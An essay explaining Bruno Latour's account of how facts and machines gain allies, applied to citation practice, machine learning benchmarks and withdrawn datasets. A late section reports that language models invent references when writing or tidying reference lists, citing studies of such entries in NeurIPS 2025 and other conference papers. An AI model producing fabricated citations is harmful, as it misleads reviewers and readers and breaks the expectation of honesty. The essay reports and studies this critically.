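# Bruno Latour's account of how scientific results gain allies, and its use to explain machine learning datasets and methods

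## What Latour set out to explain

Bruno Latour (1947–2022) was a French sociologist and anthropologist who studied scientists and engineers at work. In *Science in Action* (1987) he tried to explain how a disputed claim, or a machine that barely runs, becomes something everyone uses without thinking about it. He thought it didn't explain much to say, as common sense does, that the claim was true and the machine was good, because nobody can know this while the dispute is still going on. He looked instead at what other people did with a claim or machine after its makers released it, including whether they built on it, attacked it, paid for it or abandoned it. The approach he developed with the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law is called actor-network theory, and it explains facts, machines and institutions by the links among the people and things that sustain them. Since about 2019 researchers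 have used parts of it to explain why so much work in machine learning relies on a few datasets.

### Two objects, in use and in dispute

The book opens in October 1985 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist, switches on an Eclipse MV/8000, a minicomputer made by Data General, and a three-dimensional picture of the DNA double helix appears on the screen. His boss likes the picture, and Whittaker answers that the machine is good too. He doesn't know whether the institute will renew his fellowship, or whether any program of his can compare millions of DNA base pairs in a way that means something to a biologist. But he isn't worried about the shape of DNA or the computer.

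Latour then turns to earlier scenes. At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge in 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick cannot tell whether DNA has two strands or three, or whether its phosphate backbone is on the inside or the outside. In Westborough, Massachusetts, in 1980, Tom West's team at Data General has a prototype of the Eclipse, nicknamed Eagle, a tangle of boards and cables that crashes within seconds. West has committed to a new type of chip without knowing whether the supplier can deliver it, and his engineers remember an earlier computer that management cancelled after years of work.

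Latour took the term "black box" from cyberneticians, who study control and communication in machines and living things. When a part is too complicated to spell out, they draw a box in its place and note only what goes in and what comes out. For Latour, a black box is a fact or machine that people use for its inputs and outputs without revisiting how it was made. For Whittaker, the double helix and the Eclipse are both black boxes. Latour calls science in this settled state "ready-made science" and science whose boxes are still open "science in the making."

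In writing about AI, "black box" usually means a model whose decisions even experts with full access to the code and data struggle to explain. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from the older sense, which they use in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, a study of how research papers report the human labelling behind their data. Their example is a mass spectrometer, which laboratory staff normally trust to turn samples into signals. When a result is wildly unexpected, the staff have to ask whether the machine or the prevailing theory has failed, which opens the black box. The older sense therefore describes how people treat a thing, so an engineer who understands every circuit in a computer may still treat it as a black box in everyday work.

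Opening a black box reveals many influences that no textbook would class as technical. A friend lets West into a building at night to inspect a VAX, the rival machine from DEC. He pulls out the circuit boards and believes he sees DEC's cautious, bureaucratic style of management in them. He goes home reassured about his own design. Watson copies the chemical forms of the DNA bases out of textbooks and finds that he can pair each base neatly with its own kind. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who happens to share his office, tells him that the textbooks have the forms wrong. Every printed authority disagrees with Donohue, but Watson considers where he trained and how much he knows about hydrogen bonds, and recalls that in six months he has never heard him hold forth on a subject he didn't understand. Watson gives up the textbook forms. With Donohue's forms, adenine pairs with thymine and guanine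 with cytosine, and these pairs, which form the steps of the helix, have the same shape.

Latour uses the DNA episode to show that "Get the facts straight", which is sound advice in ready-made science, would have kept Watson on the wrong model. This is a fair use of the episode, but his material should be treated with some caution. He took the DNA story from Watson's own memoir and the Eagle story from a book by the journalist Tracy Kidder, so both are good narratives, and both end in success.

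### The first principle

Latour contrasts two explanations of why the dispute over DNA's structure ended. In the first, which he associates with ready-made science, everyone accepted Watson and Crick's structure because it was right. In the second, which he associates with science in the making, the structure became "more right" each time another person accepted it. He wants observers of a live controversy to use the second explanation.

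His reason is that the kinds of support that look decisive today had also backed failures, or had meant little to anyone. Linus Pauling, perhaps the best chemist alive, had backed a three-chain structure that broke elementary rules of chemistry. Metal models of atoms had made many wrong molecules look convincing. Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA always contains as much adenine as thymine, and as much guanine as cytosine, had been a curiosity until the new pairing made it significant. Years later, researchers in India and New Zealand were working on a "warped zipper" model which, by Latour's account, did everything the double helix did and a bit more. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence available at a given time fits more than one answer. Latour treats machines the same way. "It works" persuaded nobody about Eagle while Eagle was crashing every four hours,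 and each new group that tried the machine found new bugs for the team to remove.

Latour draws his first principle from cases like these: "The fate of facts and machines is in later users' hands". In the full wording, he adds that the qualities of facts and machines are a consequence of collective action, not its cause.

Latour illustrates the principle with an example borrowed from Callon. A company wants to build an electric car powered by fuel cells. One engineer says the company should study the behaviour of electrodes. Another replies that only a metallurgist could believe that, and that the company should hire physicists. A third would drop fuel cells and improve ordinary batteries. A fourth thinks the discussion is pointless, because drivers like acceleration and will keep buying petrol cars whatever petrol costs. The statements alone don't settle who is right. If the board funds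 the physicists, their view becomes stronger and the metallurgists' weaker, at least within the firm. If drivers then refuse to buy electric cars, the fourth speaker was right all along and the others wasted millions. For Latour, the same happens to scientific statements. A claim becomes more of a fact when a later paper takes it as given, and less of one when a later paper reexamines how the laboratory arrived at it.

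The car example is a favourable case for the principle. The speakers disagree partly about what drivers will buy, so the drivers' behaviour decides who was right. It is much less obvious that the later behaviour of chemists decides where the phosphates are in DNA. The principle can be read modestly, as a warning that an outcome nobody yet knew cannot explain how people reached it. It can also be read as the bolder claim that being true, or working well, is simply something later users confer. Latour's wording about qualities as a consequence suggests the bolder reading, and most of the dispute over his work concerns whether he can justify it.

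Latour distinguishes his rules of method from his principles. The rules are decisions an observer makes in advance, and he means them to be taken more or less together. The first is to arrive before the black box closes, or to follow the controversies that reopen it. The principles summarise what he thought a decade of case studies had shown, and he expected others to debate, falsify and replace them. A historian can therefore adopt the rules without accepting the principles.

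### Where the account came from

Latour's account began with *Laboratory Life* (1979), which he wrote with the sociologist Steve Woolgar after a long stay in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Lancaster University's *ANT Resource* (2000), an annotated bibliography of actor-network theory, lists the book as a precursor. The term "actor-network" did not exist yet, but the book already describes how facts become more solid as they gather allies, and how they lose their connection to the circumstances in which they were made.

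Callon contributed another part of the approach in 1980 with a study of the electric vehicle. In it he borrowed the word "translation" from the philosopher Michel Serres, and the term came to mean reinterpreting other people's interests to serve one's own project. Callon and Latour argued in 1981 that large actors such as states and firms can be described in the same vocabulary as small ones. Callon and Law argued in 1982 that interests take shape inside networks rather than existing beforehand. Lancaster University lists *Science in Action* as possibly the only textbook of the approach, but notes that Latour makes limited use of the actor-network notion in it.

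Venturini (2023), a sociologist writing on Latour and AI, divides Latour's theory into two parts. The first is that anything that makes a difference to what happens in society counts as an actor, including objects such as speed bumps, which slow traffic much as a police officer does. The second is that no actor accomplishes anything alone, so every action depends on a network of others. This is why *Science in Action* can discuss a molecule and a minicomputer side by side. For Latour, buying a machine without question strengthens the machine, just as believing a fact without question strengthens the fact. He coined the word "technoscience" partly to avoid repeating "science and technology".

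### The dispute between Schally and Guillemin

Latour's most detailed example of a contested fact concerns a hormone. The pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, secretes growth hormone, and by the 1960s physiologists had reason to think that the hypothalamus, just above it, triggers this secretion with a hormone of its own. Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally both searched for such substances, and had worked together in Houston from the mid-1950s. *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?* recounts that Schally left for New Orleans after five years without clear results, and the two became rivals. In 1971 Schally's group published a chain of ten amino acids, extracted from pigs, as the growth-hormone-releasing hormone, or GHRH. Other chemists pointed out that it resembled the start of one of the chains in pig haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, which suggested that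 Schally had purified a contaminant. In 1977 the two men shared in a Nobel Prize for their work on other hypothalamic hormones. In 1982 Guillemin's group dismissed Schally's structure and published a different, much longer one, from a human pancreatic tumour that had caused abnormal growth. A second team isolated the hormone from such a tumour in the same year. Biologists still accept the later result, and the review article *Hypothalamic GHRH* describes a hormone of 44 amino acids, first identified in pancreatic tumours. The published papers are real, but an endnote in Latour's book says that his version of the controversy, which draws on the journalist Nicholas Wade, is "in part fictional". The angry retorts he gives to unnamed speakers are illustrations and cannot serve as evidence of what anyone said.

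### Datasets, benchmarks and a similar question

Venturini went through Latour's writings and found only one piece on AI, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. Other people have applied Latour's account to machine learning.

To train a machine learning model, a program adjusts it until its outputs match the known answers for a large collection of examples, called the training data. Researchers then score the model on a separate test set to see how well it handles examples it has not seen. A benchmark turns this scoring into a public contest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard that ranks the models. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that a model has to identify as 0 to 9. The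 textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces its leaderboard from February 1999, where error rates range from 12 per cent for a simple method down to 0.7 per cent. The best methods now get about 99.87 per cent of the digits right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

MNIST's history also fits Latour's vocabulary, though the chapter does not use his terms. Its makers reshuffled two older collections of handwriting, one from US Census Bureau employees and one from high school students. The work that introduced MNIST was cited more than 30,000 times, and at some point the exact procedure for building the dataset was lost. Two researchers reconstructed the procedure in 2019 by matching images against one another. For years, people had been ranking methods on a dataset that nobody could have rebuilt exactly, with no evident harm. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says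 benchmarks are so common that "we take them for granted".

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, begin from the sociologist Stephen Cole's distinction between a science's frontier, where many claims compete, and its core of settled facts. They cite Latour among those who have tried to explain how a claim moves from the frontier to the core. In most sciences, they argue, this happens slowly and without central control, because researchers weigh many things at once and use or ignore a claim in their own work. Machine learning relies far more on a score. Latour's account might therefore seem to have little to explain there, since a leaderboard shows immediately who is ahead.

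A score settles an argument only among people who already accept the benchmark, and someone had to persuade them to accept it. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) ask how benchmark datasets become authoritative, and they cite *Science in Action*. They write that a dramatic improvement in results does not guarantee wide adoption. The people behind a new method or tool must also draw support from earlier literature, withstand sceptics who have their own laboratories, and win allies by translating interests. The short workshop paper leaves the question open and sets out a research programme to answer it, which would study who cites a few dominant datasets, which institutions stand behind them, and what researchers do with them day to day.

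## How a paper enlists other papers

Denton and colleagues put support from earlier literature first in their list of what the people behind a new method need. Latour devoted the opening chapter of *Science in Action* to this kind of support. He began with what happens to a single sentence when somebody places it inside another.

### Modalities and the ladder

His first example is a sentence from the Cold War, "New Soviet missiles are accurate to 100 metres". A supporter of the MX, a planned American missile, writes that the United States needs the MX because Soviet missiles are now this accurate. An opponent writes that supporters of the MX in the Pentagon have been leaking stories about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Both writers repeat the sentence, but readers who believe the first will ask where to put the MX and what it will cost, while readers who believe the second will ask who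 leaked the story and how anyone in Washington could know the figure.

Latour calls the wording around such a sentence a modality. A positive modality presents the statement as firm enough to build on and leads readers away from the circumstances that produced it, while a negative modality leads them back to those circumstances. A negative modality need not be hostile. An author who explains at length why a measurement is reliable also invites readers to think about the measurement, which they wouldn't do if the author simply used the result.

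A claim can be pictured as moving along a ladder as later authors change its wording. The table takes the claim that the hormone GHRH is a chain of 44 amino acids through all six rungs. Schally and Guillemin were both looking for this hormone, which Guillemin called GRF. The third and fifth wordings are close to sentences in Latour's book, and the others are illustrations.

| Rung | How the claim appears |
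|---|---|
| Doubted claim | "Guillemin's group claims that GHRH is a chain of 44 amino acids, but they took it from a tumour of the pancreas, not from a brain." |
| Supported claim, with doubts left | "Tests on pituitary cells suggest that this chain of 44 amino acids is GHRH, though the brain may make a different one." |
| "X has shown" | "Guillemin and colleagues have shown that GHRH is a chain of 44 amino acids." |
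| Bare statement | "GHRH is a chain of 44 amino acids." |
| Tacit knowledge | "We injected sixty mice with synthetic GHRH." |
| Part of an instrument | No sentence at all. A laboratory kit contains the synthetic chain as its reference standard. |

On the first two rungs, readers still read about the tumour and the tests, so they have plenty to question. On the third, a five-page article is reduced to a few names and a verb. On the fourth, the names disappear too. Latour points out that nobody cites Lavoisier when writing H₂O for water. On the fifth, the authors don't mention the hormone's structure, although their experiment makes sense only if chemists have the structure right. By the last rung, anyone who wants to dispute the claim has to dispute a piece of equipment that other people use every day.

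The opposite happened to Schally's own chain of ten amino acids. Other researchers discussed the purification methods and earlier failures that he would have preferred to leave in the background.

The ladder records how people treat a claim, not whether it is correct. The textbook forms of the DNA bases that misled Watson, for example, had been bare statements for years. The ladder also complicates using citation counts to measure success, because the most successful claims eventually stop being cited. The American sociologist Robert Merton, who disagreed with Latour about most of what follows, had already noticed this and called it "obliteration by incorporation".

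### What authors do to the papers they cite

Latour often writes as if papers attack and defend one another, though their authors are the ones doing it. His best example is Schally's article on GHRH, in which Schally cites 35 papers from 16 journals and books and treats them in quite different ways.

Schally cites some papers without comment. His article opens by stating as fact that the hypothalamus controls the release of growth hormone, with a reference from 1967. His rival Guillemin opens a 1982 article with the same point, so the two agreed on it. Schally cites techniques in the same way, giving a reference for the Edman degradation, a standard procedure for removing amino acids from a chain one at a time. A reader who distrusts his sequence now has to consider distrusting the procedure as well.

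The article in which Daniel Veber and five colleagues pointed out the resemblance to pig haemoglobin is a dangerous reference for Schally. He cites it in a note added just before printing and comments that the significance of the observation "remains to be established". He doesn't deny the resemblance, but he tries to keep it somewhere between fact and error so that nobody can use it against him.

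Another problem was that his material showed only weak activity when researchers measured growth hormone with a radioimmunoassay, a test that uses antibodies and a radioactive tracer. Schally countered this result by citing other published work that questioned whether the assay was adequate for rat growth hormone. If it was inadequate, the weak result would not count against his material.

Eleven years later Guillemin undermined Schally's result, as Schally had tried and failed to undermine Veber's. Guillemin's group wrote that nobody had yet unequivocally characterised the hormone, "despite earlier claims to the contrary", and cited Schally's article. The word "claims" returns Schally's result to the status of a claim. It also helps justify Guillemin's article, which would have had little point if Schally had been right.

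An author can do all this to earlier papers but has little control over later ones. Latour used the Science Citation Index, a database of who cites whom, to look up the articles that cited Veber. Every later author who cited Veber's observation took it as established and used it to undermine Schally. For Latour, this shows that Schally needed allies in the next generation of papers to support his careful wording and didn't find any. That is true, but it doesn't explain why. A chemist could check the resemblance to haemoglobin by comparing two printed sequences, which surely made Veber easier to accept as an ally than Schally.

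Authors also misuse one another's papers. They may cite a paper without reading it, for a minor detail, or to support the opposite of what its authors meant. Latour declines to call this unfair. If everyone accepts the altered version, he considers it a fact and no longer a distortion, "however much the author may protest". Greenberg's study of citations, described below, seriously challenges this view.

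Latour thinks being ignored is worse than any of this. An attack at least gives other people a reason to look at a paper, and someone may defend it. A claim becomes more or less of a fact through later statements about it, so neither can happen if nobody responds. A paper could settle a fierce controversy for good and still have no effect because no one took it up. Latour says that most papers are never read, and that getting people interested enough to read a paper is harder than getting them to believe it.

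### Defences inside the paper

Latour thinks an average person who happens to be right about a scientific question will probably lose to a large number of opponents. Galileo had written the opposite, that in the physical sciences such a person would defeat a thousand Demosthenes and a thousand Aristotles. Before even reading an article in *Nature*, someone who doubts it has to suppose that its authors, referees, editors and funders were all mistaken. The references add more people to this list, and most doubters give up at this point.

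Readers who continue meet a second line of defence, and Latour compares this layering to a fortress. Guillemin's group wrote that they had obtained three highly purified peptides (short chains of amino acids) with the activity of the hormone. The sentence refers to a figure. According to its legend, the peaks come from an instrument that separates substances, and the vertical bars show how much growth hormone the pituitary cells released. The legend also gives the size of the column, the flow rate and a reference for the cell test. A reader who still doubts the sentence is therefore also doubting a widely used instrument.

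Details that look merely technical often answer an objection in advance. The article mentions that staff diced the tumours and put them in liquid nitrogen within two to five minutes of removal, which answers the suspicion that the tissue had decayed. It also reports that one tumour contained 5,000 times more of the active substance than the group had found in rat hypothalamus, which explains how the group could succeed where Schally, working with minute amounts, had failed.

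Authors also have to connect the material they studied to the broader claim they want to make. Latour calls this stacking, and his example is an article on the kidney. The authors start with slices of flesh, which they describe first as the kidneys of three hamsters, then as hamster kidneys in general, and then as rodent kidneys. The title announces a structure found in the kidneys of mammals. If readers accept every layer, the authors have shown something about mammals, but if readers reject them all, the result applies only to three hamsters in one laboratory in 1984.

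Latour advises authors to make each layer of an argument add something, to avoid jumping straight from the first layer to the last, and to prove as much as the circumstances allow with as little as possible. Philosophers ask when a few cases justify a conclusion about many, which they call the problem of induction. Latour thinks this question has only practical answers, which depend on how strong the competition is and what readers will tolerate. This seems right about which claims readers will let pass. But an anatomist who knows how little kidneys vary among mammals has a better reason to accept a title about mammalian kidneys than a reader who is just too busy to object.

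Latour calls the last of these techniques captation, after the *captatio* of classical rhetoric. It means steering readers' objections so that, wherever they try to leave the argument, they meet something harder to dispute than what they began with. He compares the author to an engineer who builds banks because water won't flow in the right direction by itself. Guillemin's group, for example, expected readers to ask whether a substance from a pancreatic tumour was the same as the one from the brain, so they plotted the response of cells to both and showed that the curves lay on top of each other. For readers who then ask how the group fitted the curves, the paper explains the statistics.

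Authors steer readers partly by choosing which questions to leave open. At the end of his article, Schally wrote that only further studies could prove whether his molecule was the hormone active in the living body. When critics later attacked him, he could answer that he had never quite claimed that it was.

Latour guessed, without offering data, that people give up on a scientific text about 90 per cent of the time, go along with it perhaps 9 per cent of the time, and repeat the work in the remaining cases. These estimates matter to his argument because they imply that a paper's references and figures mostly influence people who will never check them.

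### Debts or persuasion

An older and more respectable account of why scientists cite one another starts from Merton's 1942 argument that science has its own moral rules. One of them, which he called "communism", is that discoveries belong to everybody. Scientists who share their discoveries get recognition in return, and a citation is a small form of it. If authors cite the work that influenced them, counting citations is a reasonable way to measure influence.

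In "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977), Nigel Gilbert argued instead that authors cite papers their readers already regard as authoritative, because they have to convince those readers that their own results are valid, new and important. These citations also show which part of the research community the authors belong to, and help create agreement about which papers are good. Latour's account descends from Gilbert's, and adds that authors change the standing of what they cite, as Guillemin did when he cited Schally.

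The two accounts can be roughly tested against each other. If citations repay debts, a paper's content should decide who cites it, but if they are mainly for persuasion, its authors' reputation should matter too. Baldi (1998), in *Normative versus social constructivist processes in the allocation of citations*, examined articles on celestial masers, natural sources of intense microwaves in space. Earlier studies had mostly looked at papers that were cited. Baldi considered pairs of articles in which the later one could have cited the earlier, whether or not it did, and used logistic regression to estimate how various factors changed the probability of a citation. Closeness of subject and approach made a clear difference, while the standing of the cited authors made little. He took this as support for Merton's account.

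It is good evidence that astrophysicists don't scatter famous names through their papers regardless of the topic. It is weaker evidence against persuasion, because an author who wants to persuade specialists also needs relevant references. His model also estimates only whether one article cites another, not how it uses the citation. Guillemin's reference to Schally would correctly count as a citation of a highly relevant paper.

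Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, surveyed 9,380 authors across academic fields about 17,154 citations in their papers. For 54 per cent of these citations, the respondents said the cited work had little or no influence on them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that citations generally acknowledge intellectual debts.

But it doesn't quite fit the rival account either. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that citations with little influence were concentrated among lightly cited papers. Authors had discovered the highly cited papers earlier in their projects, read them more closely and taken more from them. If authors cited for effect, one would expect the empty citations to go mostly to famous papers, because those impress readers most. In an experiment within the survey, the researchers showed some respondents a paper's citation count and hid it from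 others. Seeing a low count made people rate the paper's quality lower. So earlier citations change how later readers judge a paper, much as Latour would expect, and they also affect whether those readers learn anything from it.

*Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) calls citations that reflect real influence "substantive" and the rest "rhetorical". It suggests that a paper is likely to become more useful for rhetorical purposes as its citation count rises. This would give papers with an early lead a further advantage, whatever their quality.

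Smaller surveys suggest that authors have several motives at once. In *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 60 per cent of roughly 200 respondents said they cite papers because the topic is novel, and 46 per cent because the author is popular. Some 23 per cent cited papers to criticise gaps in them. About a third thought it important to please a journal's editors by citing papers from that journal, and 11 per cent admitted copying references from another paper's list. For *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles*, 49 psychologists rated every reference in one of their own articles. They considered references for ideas, methods and data analysis more important than references for general background. This distinction fits Latour's account, since Schally could also have dropped some of his 35 references without harm, but not the ones for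 his methods.

All these surveys rely on what authors remember and are willing to admit. Authors might forget an influence, and few enjoy saying that they cited an editor's journal to please him. Even so, we don't seem to have to choose between Merton and Gilbert for most papers, because an author can owe a real debt to a paper and also hope that citing it will impress the referee.

### How a hypothesis about muscle became a fact

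The closest test of the ladder comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced one belief through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief is that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. He extracted their statements about the belief and the 675 citations attached to them, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked his work on 17 per cent of the papers.

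Ten papers contained most of the original data on whether the molecules were there. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical biopsy.

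The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received 6 per cent. Nobody had refuted the critical papers, but other authors generally didn't mention them, including the laboratory that had produced all four supportive papers and two of the critical ones. These counts illustrate Latour's point about being ignored. By 2007 the belief had 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones.

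Much of the growth came from papers with no new data on the question. Greenberg counted the chains of citations leading from one supportive statement to another, and found that 95 per cent of them ran through four review articles by the same research group, compared with about 8 per cent for four randomly chosen papers. The total number of chains, about 220,000, is less informative, because adding one link to a dense network creates a great many new chains.

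Greenberg also traced how the hypothesis that beta amyloid builds up before other signs of disease came to be stated as fact. One early paper said that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before the other damage. In all, 27 papers mentioned the idea in some form, and nine of the 37 citations they gave for it led to papers that said nothing about the order of events. Greenberg calls the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone "citation transmutation". He doesn't use Latour's vocabulary, but the change from "may represent" to "precedes" is the removal of a modality.

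Greenberg also used freedom of information law to obtain nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Eight contained the same kinds of biased or invented support as the journal papers, and some used it to justify the request for money.

Greenberg chose one belief in one specialty because he thought it mattered for patients, so his study doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. Its description of how it can happen fits Latour's account remarkably well, but it also exposes a difficulty for him. Greenberg calls the authority of the belief "unfounded", a judgement he could make only because he compared what authors said about earlier papers with what those papers reported. In one case, three articles cited a paper as confirming the belief, although it had reported neither beta amyloid nor its parent protein in three of five patients and only a few affected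 fibres in the other two. On Latour's view, the three articles' version would have stopped being a distortion if everyone had accepted it, even though the five patients' biopsies would have been the same.

Latour could reply that Greenberg is another later user of the papers he cites, and that his article is a very long negative modality. That seems fair. But if the article persuades, it does so because anyone can check the cited papers and see that Greenberg described them correctly. Latour's theory treats faithful and unfaithful citation alike, so it has trouble explaining why this accuracy should count in Greenberg's favour.

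### Datasets still in use after withdrawal

Machine learning researchers cite datasets as well as papers, and they can download a dataset and build on it directly. This lets us see what happens when the makers of a popular dataset try to withdraw it.

DukeMTMC was a collection of surveillance video recorded by eight cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts that the dataset's makers filmed people without their consent and distributed the footage to researchers in the United States, Europe and China. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's large set of face photographs. Both datasets were taken down in 2019, after the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated them and the *Financial Times* reported on them.

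Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what people did next. They collected papers that cited these two datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or anything derived from the three, and coded a sample of 946 by whether each had used the data. In a sample of one fifth of the relevant papers, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 papers, including uses of each dataset's derivatives. They treat these counts as lower bounds because they had no way to find every derivative.

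Most of this use involved derivatives. For instance, researchers used the original DukeMTMC video much less often than DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for testing whether a program can recognise the same person in different pictures. Peng and colleagues also found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered face recognition models other people had trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three repeated the dataset's original restriction to non-commercial research.

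Latour's ladder usefully describes this, although Peng and colleagues do not refer to it. A trained model is the last rung. Somebody who downloads a face recognition model trained on MS-Celeb-1M depends on the dataset's photographs but never handles them, and may not know which ones were used. Deleting the original files does not change the model.

The withdrawals also came without a clear negative modality. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over", which gave others no reason to stop using it. One of the makers of DukeMTMC apologised and acknowledged a breach of the university's rules on human-subjects research, but not through any official channel for the dataset. A researcher who visited either website would have found filler text or an error message. Peng and colleagues compare this with retracted papers, which researchers also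 keep citing, partly because many copies carry no retraction notice.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that by December 2022 only four projects on GitHub were still using MS-Celeb-1M, down from the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found earlier. The drop may be real, but the later researchers searched Google for the dataset's name together with "GitHub", which could easily miss a project that offers a trained model without prominently naming the dataset it was trained on.

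These cases support Latour's claim that makers can't decide the fate of what they make, but they give less support to his account of how allies join. Researchers used DukeMTMC-ReID without anyone having to out-argue them, because the images were free and already cropped, and collecting new ones would have cost far more. Some allies stay because switching would be expensive, whatever they think of the dataset or method they are using.

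### References to papers that do not exist

Some conference papers, mostly from 2025 onwards, cite nonexistent papers as allies. Language models sometimes invent references when asked to write or tidy a reference list. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most important machine learning conferences. The data came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. It had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff then checked the references the software flagged. Three to five reviewers had read each paper.

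Ansari judged the whole reference to be invented in 66 of the 100 cases. Another 27 mixed real and invented details, such as real authors with a title they never used. In four cases the most obvious fault was a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper. Two were unfinished, and one listed its first author as "Firstname Lastname".

Ansari thinks the references got through because they look right in several ways at once, with a plausible title, perhaps a familiar name, and perhaps a working link. He reports that every one of the 100 combined at least two kinds of failure, but this carries little weight because his procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. He also didn't observe or question any reviewers. The unfinished references suggest a simpler explanation. A reviewer who reads "Firstname Lastname" is unlikely to be fooled, so probably nobody read it.

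Other conferences have the same problem, and the numbers have risen quickly. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. In research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 464 suspicious references and, after conservative manual checks, confirmed that 30 were invented. At SIGCSE TS, which had complete proceedings available for both years, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Invented references are still a small share of all references.

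At first, this seems to strongly support Latour's account. He said that a list of references intimidates readers who will never follow it up, and these references could have had no other effect. He also warned authors that a determined reader might trace their references and find some wrong or irrelevant.

But the invented references may not have persuaded the reviewers they got past. Most of the affected NeurIPS papers contained only one or two, and the reviewers may well have accepted those papers for their experiments without looking at the reference list. None of these studies compared how reviewers rate a paper with and without the invented entries. If the ratings would have been the same, the invented papers weren't allies in any useful sense, and perhaps many of the real references in the same lists weren't either. This would fit Teplitskiy and colleagues' finding that over half of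 citations reflect little or no influence.

Latour's argument also depends on the cited papers existing. He says that a sceptic who attacks a well-referenced paper must be ready to challenge the papers it cites. If a reference is invented, the sceptic needs only to search for its title. Other authors can still repeat the reference. One of the invented references in the NeurIPS papers had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later removed it. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the reference from that preprint, though someone may just have copied it. However often authors repeat it, readers won't find the method it supposedly describes.

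The biggest change since 1987 is that convincing detail takes much less work to fake. Latour mentions a young biologist, Spector, who hid a fabrication in a four-page methods section in which only one sentence was false. Latour took some comfort from this, because needing so much honest-looking detail put fraud beyond the reach of "just any crook". An author can now get a page of plausible references in seconds, and may not even know that some of them are false. Ansari wants conferences to check every reference automatically when authors submit a paper, which would make looking up references almost as easy as generating them.

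## How sceptics test a claim by building a rival laboratory

A reader who still doesn't believe a paper after checking every reference can go and watch the experiment. Latour calls the few who do this dissenters, and he devotes the second chapter of *Science in Action* to them because they find out what produced a paper's figures.

### A visit to the laboratory

Latour imagines a dissenter who has read a paper claiming that endorphin, a substance from the brain, acts like morphine. The paper's author, whom Latour calls the Professor, invites the dissenter to come and see. A short piece of guinea pig gut hangs in a glass chamber, still contracting regularly. Each contraction sends an electric pulse that moves a pen, which draws a row of even peaks on a moving strip of paper. When the Professor injects endorphin, the peaks shrink. They recover after he injects naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine.

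The row of peaks is an inscription, meaning a trace, graph, table or number that an instrument produces and a paper can display. Latour calls any set-up an instrument, whatever its size or price, if its output is used as visual evidence in a scientific text. The piece of gut counts, and so does a primatologist with binoculars and a pencil if she turns her notes on baboons into a graph. An ordinary thermometer counted in the eighteenth century but usually doesn't now, because its readings are only a step towards some other result.

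What counts as a single instrument depends on how much people are disputing. In the 1960s the physicist Raymond Davis installed a huge tank in an old gold mine in South Dakota to detect neutrinos, particles from the sun that hardly ever interact with anything. Someone who trusts Davis treats the whole installation as one instrument that counts neutrinos. A sceptic sees a tank and a Geiger counter that clicks when argon atoms decay, and Davis has to defend each part separately.

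A visitor to the mine sees marks that stand for clicks, and the Professor's visitor sees peaks getting smaller. The scientists supply the words "neutrino" and "endorphin", so Latour calls each scientist a spokesperson, someone who speaks for people or things that do not speak for themselves. His other example is Bill, a shop steward who tells a manager that the workers want a 3 per cent rise and will strike for it. An actant is any person or thing that a spokesperson represents, so the workers, neutrinos and endorphin are all actants.

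Latour uses one word for people and things because their spokespersons face the same suspicion. Bill may be voicing his own wishes, and the Professor may have mixed up two syringes. Both can answer the suspicion by letting the doubter check directly. Bill asks the crowd through a loudspeaker whether it wants 3 per cent, and the manager hears the roar. The Professor hands over the syringes, and the dissenter gets identical curves from morphine and endorphin himself. But the comparison hides the fact that workers, unlike a piece of gut, know what is being said about them and can go along with it out of politeness. Some may cheer only because that is how people behave on the shop floor, as the foremen later tell the manager.

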